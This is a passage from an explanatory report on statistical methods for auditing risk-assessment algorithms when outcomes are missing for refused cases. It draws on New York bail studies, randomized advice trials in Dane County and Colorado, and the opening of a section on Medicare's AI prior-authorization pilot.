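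No judge releases every defendant, but we can estimate the misconduct rate of such a judge from the rates of real judges. In the table above, the judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants have misconduct rates of 20, 22 and 24 percent. The rate rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so extending the trend in a straight line gives 26 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. Extending a trend beyond the data like this is called extrapolation.

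From this result, we can also estimate how many of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, though not which ones. If 260 of every 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct, and 216 of the 900 released by the lenient judge did, then 44 of the 100 this judge jailed would have. That 44% rate is much higher than the 24% among those released, as we would expect if the judge has some ability to spot risk.

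In New York, some judges released at least 85 percent of their defendants. Arnold and colleagues fitted separate curves for white and Black defendants. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, with a standard error of 1.6 points for each. Among the defendants whom judges released, the rates were about 27 and 34 percent.

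### Comparing equally qualified people

We can now measure whether an algorithm treats equally qualified people alike. Call a defendant qualified if they would not commit misconduct when released. For each group, the calculation uses three numbers:

- m, the share of the group that is qualified
- a, the share for whom the algorithm recommends release
- c, the covariance between being qualified and getting a release recommendation, which measures how closely the two go together

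If recommendations had nothing to do with qualification, the share of people who are both qualified and recommended would be a × m. The covariance is the amount by which the true share exceeds this, so the true share is a × m + c. Dividing by m gives the recommendation rate among the qualified:

a + c/m

The same reasoning for everyone else gives the rate among the unqualified:

a − c/(1 − m)

In an invented example, Group 1 has m = 0.80, a = 0.75 and c = 0.04, and Group 2 has m = 0.74, a = 0.65 and c = 0.037. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group.

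| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 800 | 740 |
| Recommended for release | 750 | 650 |
| Qualified and recommended | 640 | 518 |
| Recommendation rate among the qualified | 80% | 70% |
| Unqualified and recommended | 110 | 132 |
| Recommendation rate among the unqualified | 55% | 51% |

The algorithm recommends release for 75 percent of Group 1 and 65 percent of Group 2, a raw gap of 10 points. Some of this gap might be justified, since Group 1 has more qualified people. The gap is also 10 points among qualified people, and about 4 among unqualified people. Arnold and colleagues average these two gaps, weighting them by the qualified and unqualified shares of the whole population. Since 77 percent of people are qualified, the average is about 8.7 points. The difference in qualification accounts for only 1.3 points of the raw gap.

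The auditor can find a by running the algorithm on every file, but m and c both depend on the missing outcomes. The earlier extrapolation gives m, since a misconduct rate of 26 percent means that 74 percent are qualified. A second extrapolation gives c. For each judge, the auditor calculates the share of released defendants who committed misconduct even though the algorithm recommended their release. If this share is 12.0, 12.4 and 12.8 percent for the three judges, the line reaches 13.2 percent at a release rate of 100 percent, which corresponds to the 132 people in the table. The algorithm's other 518 release recommendations must have gone to qualified people, which gives c, though the auditor never learns who those people are.

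### The algorithm and the judges

Arnold and colleagues built the algorithm they audited. They trained it on released defendants, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cut-off to recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

In the published version of their paper, Arnold and colleagues report that the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, even though race was not an input. This was 76 percent of the raw gap of 10.4 points. The abstract of their working paper gives 8 points and 77 percent. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

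Most of the gap came from defendants who would have committed misconduct. Dividing the published averages as in the example, we estimate that the algorithm recommended release for about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the Black defendants. Among qualified defendants, the gap was 2 or 3 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm therefore wrongly recommended release more often for white defendants, but there is no clear evidence that it wrongly recommended detention more often for Black defendants. Equality of opportunity, a common fairness standard, applies only to qualified people, so an auditor who used it could have missed the problem.

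Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap from released defendants alone. This estimate was only 1.2 points lower, a difference at the margin of statistical significance. Selective labels therefore had little effect on this measurement, but an auditor could not have known that without an estimate that included the jailed defendants.

The 2022 study applies the same approach to the judges themselves. It needs only the first extrapolation, because every person a judge released has a recorded outcome. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and 4.2 points of this gap (62 percent) remained among defendants with the same misconduct potential. The study estimates that at least 87 percent of judges contributed to the gap. It attributes the gap partly to racial bias and partly to statistical discrimination, in which a judge treats people differently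 because their group is riskier on average.

Auditors often adjust for criminal history and type of crime, but doing so here would have removed 0.7 of the 4.2 points. If the police and courts treated Black defendants more harshly in the past, those defendants will have worse records than white defendants who pose the same risk. Adjusting for criminal history then hides some of the unequal treatment.

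At about the same overall release rate, the algorithm's gap was almost twice the judges'. But Arnold and colleagues read the results of Kleinberg and colleagues as showing that algorithms can reduce racial disparities and be more accurate than judges. Whether an algorithm increases or reduces disparity depends on how developers build it and which disparity an auditor measures.

### Building a corrected algorithm

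The same judges can help remove the gap. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studies algorithms that, like most pretrial risk scores, multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. We can trace the racial gap in such an algorithm to individual inputs.

Suppose that, among defendants with the same misconduct potential, Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction, and a conviction adds 15 points to the risk score. Prior convictions would then raise Black defendants' average score by 1.5 points (0.10 × 15) relative to that of equally risky white defendants. Doing this calculation for every input and adding the results gives the total gap.

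The correction subtracts the average difference from the input before the algorithm uses it. A prior conviction normally counts as 1 and no conviction as 0, but for Black defendants these values become 0.9 and −0.1. The input then has the same average for equally risky white and Black defendants, so it adds nothing to the gap, whatever weight the algorithm gives it. Calculating the difference requires outcomes for everyone, including people in jail, so the researchers estimate it by again extrapolating across judges.

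All 12 inputs in Arnold and colleagues' New York model differed by race among defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all raised Black defendants' scores. The conventional algorithm scored Black defendants an average of 2.5 points higher for risk than equally risky white defendants. The corrected algorithm removed this gap and had a 12.1 percent lower mean squared error, a standard measure of prediction error. Arnold and colleagues call this improvement in both fairness and accuracy a rare "free lunch". The published version, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), also reports both improvements.

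The improvements have separate causes, however. The conventional algorithm learned only from released defendants. Choosing the weights to suit all defendants reduced the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then made the algorithm slightly less accurate. A court that already had good predictions for all its defendants would therefore lose a little accuracy by removing the gap. The accuracy figures also depend on the extrapolation, since nobody has observed how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

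It's unclear whether a US court could legally use the corrected algorithm. A conventional algorithm may violate the rule against disparate impact, which prohibits some policies that harm a protected group even if they never mention that group. But the corrected algorithm uses each defendant's race explicitly, which may violate the rule against disparate treatment.

### What the extrapolation assumes

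The curve has to stay accurate beyond the most lenient judge. In our example, that judge's cases show only that between 216 and 316 of every 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released, depending on how many of the 100 people in jail would do so. Extending the line gives 260, but the data don't rule out 300, which would be correct if those 100 people were much more dangerous than the trend suggests.

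Suppose the true number of unqualified people in Group 2 is 300, and the algorithm would jail all 40 of the additional ones. It still recommends release for 518 qualified people, but out of 700 instead of 740, so their release rate rises from 70 to 74 percent. The rate for unqualified people falls from 51 to 44 percent. The gap with Group 1 shrinks from 10 points to 6 among the qualified and grows from 4 to 11 among the unqualified, but the average gap only falls from 8.7 points to about 7.3. In this example, the overall measure of discrimination is much less sensitive to the extrapolation than its two parts are. That is a reason to be careful with the finding that the New York gap came mostly from unqualified defendants.

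Arnold and colleagues tried three kinds of curve. The overall gap was 8.6 points with a straight line, 8.0 with a quadratic curve, and 7.9 with a flexible curve that relies mainly on the most lenient judges. The similar results suggest that the choice among these curves matters little, but all three assume that the trend continues smoothly into cases that no judge would release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that when experts decide, we cannot assume every case has a meaningful chance of getting a recorded outcome. If all 268 judges would jail a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to compare with, even when judges are assigned at random.

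Judges also differ in how well they spot risk. The method of Arnold and colleagues allows judges to rank defendants differently, and if skill is unrelated to leniency, differences in skill only scatter the points around the curve. But suppose the more lenient judges are less skilled, so that the three misconduct rates are 20, 22.5 and 25 percent. The line then reaches 27.5 percent at full release, even if the true rate for all defendants is still 26. Skill doesn't affect the misconduct rate of a judge who releases everyone, so the true curve would have to bend as the release rate approached 100 percent. A curve that relies on the most lenient judges reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

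Evidence suggests that judges' skill varies in New York. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* covers a study in which Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. For the extrapolation, the number of these judges matters less than whether they are mainly the lenient or the strict ones.

The method also relies on exclusion, the assumption that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or jailing people. But judges also decide whether to set bail and how much, as Liu and colleagues observe. About 14 percent of New York defendants got out by posting bail, and having money at stake may make them more likely to return to court. If lenient judges also set lower bail, the curve mixes the effect of releasing riskier people with the effect of giving defendants less reason to return. Arnold and colleagues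 consider the assumption standard and cite earlier studies that support it.

### Misconduct as the measure of merit

Even with perfect extrapolation, we would only learn who would miss court or get arrested again, and an arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behavior, their recorded misconduct will exaggerate their risk. Some of the difference in release rates will then look justified when it isn't, so the audit will understate the discrimination. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that over-policing and discrimination in housing and jobs may affect misconduct rates. They aim to measure the discrimination that the release decision adds, taking those earlier injustices as given.

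That aim makes sense for auditing a judge or an algorithm, neither of which controls the police. It also follows the law, which tells bail judges to consider misconduct. But an algorithm that passes the audit may still treat people unequally if we compare them by what they do instead of what the police record. The corrected algorithm has the same limitation.

The measure also counts a missed court date the same as a violent crime. Arnold and colleagues rebuilt their corrected algorithm using only missed court dates, only new arrests, and misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and got similar results each time.

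### Reporting a range

An auditor who doesn't trust the extrapolation can report bounds. Under random assignment, each judge's results give a range for the misconduct rate among all defendants. For the strict judge, at least 140 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released, and at most 440 if everyone that judge jailed would have too. The middle judge's range is 176 to 376, and the lenient judge's is 216 to 316. The true number must lie in all three ranges, so the auditor can report the lenient judge's, which falls inside the other two.

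Rambachan and colleagues calculate such ranges separately for defendants with similar files. This can narrow the ranges, because a judge who is strict overall may still release nearly everyone charged with a minor drug offense. Their method also works without random assignment if the auditor assumes a limit on how much the refused people differ from the approved. Suppose judges release 80 percent of the people with a certain kind of file, and 20 percent of those released commit misconduct. Without any assumption about the people jailed, the misconduct rate if everyone with that kind of file were released would be between 16 and 36 percent. If the people jailed are one to two times as risky as those released, it would be between 20 and 24 percent.

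An auditor can also use a proxy, a related outcome that we observe for everyone. A bank may not know whether a refused applicant would have repaid its loan, but it may know whether they defaulted on a credit card. The auditor must then assume that credit card default predicts loan repayment as well for refused applicants as for approved ones.

Rambachan and colleagues tried their approach on personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden differences between applicants, a credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this disparity to disappear. The bank's staff or a regulator can debate whether differences that large are plausible, which is more useful than debating whether hidden differences exist at all.

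Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the choice of judge as a formal instrument, like the coin toss between patent examiners. Under an additional assumption, this gives an exact misconduct rate without extrapolation. The formula divides the difference in observed misconduct between judges by the difference in releases. For the lenient and strict judges, this is

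(216 − 140) / (900 − 700) = 0.38

But we already know that the rate for all defendants is at most 31.6 percent. The formula is wrong here because it treats the people whose release depends on the judge as typical of everyone. It is correct only if, among people with similar files, the judge's effect on a person's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk. In our example, most low-risk people go free whichever judge they get, so this condition fails. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong. They also derive bounds, which they use to train algorithms that perform well across the whole range.

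The range can be narrower if we only want to know which of two policies is better, because people whom both policies would refuse don't affect the comparison (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*).

The lenient judge jailed 100 people, and the algorithm would release 30 of them. We count a decision as correct if it releases a qualified person or jails an unqualified one. The judge made between 684 and 784 correct decisions, and the algorithm would make between 690 and 790. From these ranges alone, the algorithm could make anywhere from 94 fewer correct decisions than the judge to 106 more. But the algorithm would also jail the other 70 people, so it and the judge are either both right or both wrong about each of them. Excluding those people narrows the range by more than two-thirds, to between 24 fewer correct decisions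 and 36 more, though we still don't know which is better.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

An institution that learns its algorithm is unfair needs to know whether a better one is possible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* describes each algorithm by three numbers: its error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm with the same inputs is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. Similarly, under US employment law, even a selection procedure with a good business reason is illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests.

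Liu, Molinari and Velez found a way to answer this for some algorithms without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. They fill in every missing outcome so that the current algorithm's decision is correct, which makes it as hard as possible to beat. Suppose that, in each group, an alternative disagrees with the current algorithm about 50 people whom judges jailed. The test counts the alternative as wrong about all 50. If the alternative makes 60 fewer errors than the current algorithm on the people whom judges released, it still makes 10 fewer errors overall. It is therefore more accurate in both groups whatever the missing outcomes are. If it also doesn't widen the gap in approval rates, the current algorithm is not on the frontier.

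This result is strong when it applies, but an algorithm can easily pass the test simply because many outcomes are missing. The test also measures fairness by the gap in approval rates, which ignores differences in qualification. To locate the frontier exactly, and for any measure of fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez have to assume that people with recorded outcomes are like people with the same files whose outcomes are missing. This assumption may well be false in New York, because judges meet the defendants in person and can see things that aren't in the files.

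The methods differ most in whether they need random assignment.

| Method | Needs random assignment? | Main additional assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Yes | None for policies stricter than a lenient judge's | One misconduct rate |
| Extrapolation (Arnold and colleagues) | Yes | The trend continues beyond the most lenient judge | One estimate of the gap |
| Exact formula (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | The judge's effect on release is unrelated to risk | One error rate |
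| Bounds from differences between judges (Rambachan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues) | Yes | None about the people in jail | A range |
| Bounds from limits or proxies (Rambachan and colleagues) | No | Refused people differ by a limited amount, or the proxy is equally informative about them | A range |
| Comparison of two policies (Guerdan and colleagues) | Only if the bounds come from differences between judges | Depends on the bounds | A range for the difference |
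| Frontier test (Liu, Molinari and Velez) | No | None about the missing outcomes | Whether a certain improvement exists |
| Exact frontier (Liu, Molinari and Velez) | No | Nothing hidden affects both release and misconduct | The whole frontier |

All of these methods need some approved cases. The frontier test, for example, excludes any kind of file for which every outcome is missing, so it could not assess a system that always refuses applicants below a fixed score.

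The audit also requires that outcomes in approved cases show whether approval was right. A defendant's appearance in court or a borrower's repayment of a loan shows this fairly well. An insurer that pays for a month in a nursing facility learns how the patient recovered with the care, but not how they would have done without it, which is often what the insurer and the doctor disagree about.

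## Two trials that randomized whether staff saw an algorithm's advice

The New York algorithms existed only on researchers' computers. Two agencies have tested algorithms in real use by showing the advice to their staff in randomly chosen cases. In a Wisconsin bail court, the advice changed some decisions but had no detectable effect on crime or missed court dates. At a Colorado child protection agency, fewer children went to the hospital with injuries when staff saw the advice.

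### Bail hearings in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. In 2017 the county began a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

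In the trial described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an employee numbered the court's cases in order of arrival. Clerks calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case's number was even. Nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job or family.

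The first analyses cover 1,891 people who had hearings in the trial's first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses their cases to study whether the score improved the judge's decisions. The counts in the table come from a preprint with the same title (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
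|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it and 75.5 percent after seeing it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The mix of people who faced cash bail changed, but the total number hardly did (238 and 243), so someone who compared only the bail rates would miss the advice's effect. Among people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43 to 52 percent, and among the others it fell from 15 to 11 percent.

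### Comparing two unknown error rates

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or require cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Court records show the first kind but not the second, because of selective labels. We therefore can't calculate the judge's error rate, with or without the advice, but we can calculate how much the advice changes it.

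Random assignment makes the two groups alike. Let q be the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. We don't know q, but it should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. Without the advice, 211 of those people committed a new crime and 494 did not. With the advice, 202 did and 503 did not.

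| Share of all cases in the group | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (mistake) | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime (mistake) | q − 52.4% | q − 53.1% |
| All mistakes | q − 30.0% | q − 31.8% |

The third row follows from the second. If 52.4 percent of the group were harmless people who got a signature bond, the remaining harmless people must have faced cash bail. Given the data, q could be between about 53 and 78 percent, so the judge's error rate without the advice could be anywhere from 23 to 48 percent. But q cancels when we subtract one column from the other, so we can still tell that the judge's error rate was a little under 2 percentage points lower with the advice.

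This simple estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points, so it gives no evidence of a real improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the details of each case, and also found no significant change overall or by race or sex. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

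The calculation also requires that the advice affect defendants' conduct only through the choice between signature bond and cash bail (a form of exclusion). Ben-Michael and colleagues rely on defendants not knowing whether the judge saw the score. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecution and defense lawyers could see it too, and a defense lawyer might well mention it to a client. The full recommendation also covered supervision after release. If the advice led the judge to order more check-ins for people on signature bonds, their conduct could change even though the bail decision didn't, and q would no longer be the same in both groups.

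### An algorithm-only court that nobody ran

The same data can show how the formula might have performed if its recommendations had automatically become decisions. No group in the trial had its cases decided this way, but clerks calculated the score for everyone, so we know what the formula would have decided. As in any comparison of two policies, only the cases they would decide differently affect the result.

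In the group where the advice was hidden, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail. Their conduct is on record. Suppose 49 of them, about a quarter, committed a new crime and 146 did not. The judge also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and we don't know how they would have behaved if given one. The table shows the two extremes of how they might have behaved.

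| Change if the formula decided alone | If all 89 would have committed no crime | If all 89 would have committed a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 57 more | 146 more |
| Signature bonds followed by a crime | 49 fewer | 40 more |
| All mistakes | 8 more | 186 more |

In this example, the formula requires more unnecessary cash bail than the judge whatever the missing outcomes are, but it could lead to more or fewer signature bonds followed by a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. They could also narrow the range for both groups by using the records from cases where the judge saw the advice, as with the lenient judge's records in the earlier bail example. Fewer outcomes are missing from those records because 89 percent of the people recommended for a signature bond got one, compared with 85 percent when the advice was hidden.

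Whether the judge did better than the formula overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crimes, the evidence favors the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favored the formula.

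Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model this way. They gave Llama 3, an open model, the facts behind each score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the judge, with many more unnecessary demands for bail in every subgroup. The test appeared in the October 2024 preprint, so the model is more than two years old and the result is a poor guide to current models. Llama 3 also didn't have the police account or the lawyers' remarks. Researchers could repeat the test with a newer model on the same 1,891 cases without running another trial.

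### The final results

The trial ran until the end of 2019, and researchers then followed the defendants for two years. Griffin and colleagues again found modest shifts toward the recommendations. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the advice was available and 58 percent when it wasn't. Most of the difference came from more people getting bail of $500 or less when the advice was available.

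Across all cases, 28 percent of defendants committed a new crime when the advice was available, compared with 27 percent when it wasn't. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. About 13 in every 100 defendants with that rating had to pay for release because their case number was even, with no measurable improvement in the county's safety.

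Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail had little effect on conduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

If the second explanation is right, the measure of error in the earlier analysis has a serious weakness, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime after paying bail. A judge could improve on this measure while preventing hardly any crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, but accounting for both requires stronger assumptions.

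The county ended the randomization without waiting for these findings. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. By then the county had been using the score for all these defendants for four years.

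### Child protection in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial run in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone there reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator, and does so for about 30 percent of reports.

The tool in this trial gave each child a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Its developers trained it on records of about 500,000 past reports. It relied mostly on the household's history with the agency and did not use race. The workers knew the current allegation, but the tool did not use it. Unlike the Dane County formula, the tool did not recommend a decision.

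Grimon and Mills randomized households and kept each family in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children and about 170 workers. Using the tool was voluntary, but workers mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The main results compare all children in the two groups, whether or not the workers looked at the score.

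| Outcome | Average without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions, per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

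Selective labels don't affect this comparison. The hospital records cover every child, whether or not the agency investigated, and nobody has to decide which investigations were correct.

The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not overwhelming. All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the changes is significant at the 5 percent level by itself. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the way they combined them or the focus on the worst 1 percent. Counting separate visits instead of using the index gives a p-value of 0.100. Scores were temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of children in the tool group, and these children did no better than children in the control group, as we would expect if the score caused the improvement.

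The total number of investigations didn't change, and workers didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group. The agency did not intervene for these children in either group, so the teams with the tool probably chose safer children not to investigate. This difference is only marginally significant, but investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the cases they visited in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the other group.

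The workers' notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed.

### Results for Black children

Only 3.6 percent of the children in the trial, about 170, were Black. Among children in the control group with below-median scores, the agency investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. Grimon and Mills found no sign that harm to low-scoring Black children rose as a result, though they had too little data to detect an increase reliably.

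A drop of this size would matter a great deal to families, since investigations can be intrusive and traumatic. But dividing Black children by group and score may leave as few as 23 in the smallest subgroup. Across all Black children, the estimated drop in investigations was an imprecise 13 points. We should treat this as a promising result to test in a county with a larger Black population.

The same caution applies to the finding that the tool roughly halved gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, because none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used a statistical command.

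### Estimating what the score alone would do

State law requires an investigation for some allegations regardless of the family's history, so the trial couldn't use the score alone to determine whom to investigate. Grimon and Mills instead applied a hypothetical rule to the control group, under which the 30 percent of children with the highest scores would be investigated.

| Workers without the tool | Score alone | Outcome used for the score alone |
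|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Would investigate | The child's recorded outcome |
| Did not investigate | Would not investigate | The child's recorded outcome |
| Investigated | Would not investigate | The recorded outcome, assuming the child loses nothing without the investigation |
| Did not investigate | Would investigate | The recorded outcome, improved by an assumed benefit of investigation |

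The third row is designed to favor the score. The fourth depends on how much an investigation helps, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. Even with the advantage in the third row, the score alone did slightly worse than workers with the tool, unless investigations help much more than seems realistic, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool would outperform full automation, which is plausible but unproven for children's health.

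Their evidence on who gets investigated is stronger because it doesn't depend on unobserved outcomes. Using the score alone would lead to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the tool.

They also considered a milder rule that would require an investigation for every child with a score of 20. Without the tool, children with this score whom workers did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the rule might have helped. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1. Workers with the tool had apparently already found most of the children in danger, and a mandatory rule would have added many investigations for little gain.

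### Why the results might differ

The trials' results may have differed because of the scores and the decisions they informed, not because advice works for social workers but not for judges. The Colorado score predicted later harm fairly well, whereas the Dane County score barely distinguished people who would miss court from those who would not. Even perfect advice can't do much if the decision it informs has little effect, and the two decisions differed in this respect. An investigation can lead to services or remove a child from danger, while bail may have changed the conduct of only one defendant in 20.

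The trials also measured different outcomes. One measured new arrests, which, as in New York, partly reflect what the police do. The other measured hospital visits, which are closer to what the agency is trying to prevent but miss any harm that never leads to a visit.

The trials also differ in how many people received the advice. Grimon and Mills describe the early Dane County analysis as an evaluation of only one judge, though the final report refers to commissioners in the plural. With one judge, even a very precise estimate may reflect that person's habits, and a different judge might follow the formula more often or ignore it. The Colorado result averages over about 170 people who decided in teams, which makes it a better guide to what a whole agency might do. But it comes from one county, and team discussion may partly explain why the tool worked.

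### Workers who learn, tire or forget

Both trials randomized cases, so the same staff decided some cases with advice and others without it. Seeing advice on some cases can change how staff decide the others, a problem that drug trials rarely have. A worker who has seen 200 scores may start to notice the same warning signs in cases where the score is hidden. The control cases then improve as well, and the measured benefit is too small. Or the worker may come to depend on the score and do worse without it, which makes the advice look more useful than it is.

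*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, by Wang and Baiocchi (2026), separates these effects by comparing staff with different histories. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed addressed how people adapt. The invented example below shows the share of cases that turn out well after some months.

| Worker's experience so far | Advice on today's case? | Cases that turn out well |
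|---|---|---|
| Never had advice | No | 70% |
| Never had advice | Yes | 76% |
| Always had advice | Yes | 72% |
| Always had advice | No | 66% |

Advice raises the success rate by 6 points the first time a worker sees it (the immediate effect). Workers who have always had advice do 4 points worse with it than first-time users, perhaps because they have stopped checking it carefully (the habituation effect). The benefit of giving everyone advice all the time is therefore 2 points (the global effect). If the system breaks down, workers who are used to the advice do 4 points worse than if they had never had it (the skilling effect).

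Now suppose the agency randomizes cases. Every worker sees advice about half the time, so all of them become partly used to it and partly dependent on it. They might succeed in 74 percent of cases with advice and 68 percent without. The measured benefit would be 6 points, but full adoption would bring only 2.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing staff instead, in what they call a stepped double wedge design. One group would always have the advice, a second would never have it, a third would start receiving it at staggered dates, and a fourth would lose it at staggered dates. At any given time, the agency could compare experienced users with new ones, and staff who had just lost the advice with staff who never had it.

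Randomizing workers gives less precise estimates than randomizing cases. Differences in workers' skill and strictness cancel out when each worker decides some cases with the algorithm's advice and some without it, but they add noise when each worker decides only one kind. With 170 workers, there are only 170 random assignments, however many cases they decide. The design also assumes that workers don't influence one another. That assumption would fail in Colorado, where the teams changed from day to day and a worker with access to the score would often sit beside one without it. A court with only one bail judge can't use the design.

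Randomizing cases may then be the only option, but researchers can still look for signs of carry-over. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to each person's first case, partly out of concern about carry-over. Imai and colleagues tested whether advice in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions and found no evidence that it did, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills checked whether children in the control group fared differently on days when the team saw more scores. They found no significant effect, but the margins of error were wide.

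Grimon and Mills also split the trial into four periods. The tool's benefit was similar in the first three and absent in the last. Workers may have stopped paying attention to the score, or learned enough from it to do as well without it. Another explanation, which they consider possible, is that the hospital records ended too soon after the last children entered the trial. Comparing the two groups of children can't show which explanation is right, because the same workers decided for both.

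## Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot: what random assignment of contractors could show

In Dane County and Colorado, public officials made every decision, and an algorithm only advised them. Medicare is the US health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Since January 2026, in six states, it has let private companies with AI tools decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. Some of these companies refuse far more requests than others, but their refusal rates don't show which companies are making mistakes. Dividing one state's requests at random between two companies could show how refusals affect patients. The comparison would require a very large number of requests, and a slow or disorganized company could still distort the result.

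The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the pilot WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization, though private Medicare plans routinely do, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

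CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031, though Congress may stop it sooner. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on December 11.

### How the companies review requests and earn money

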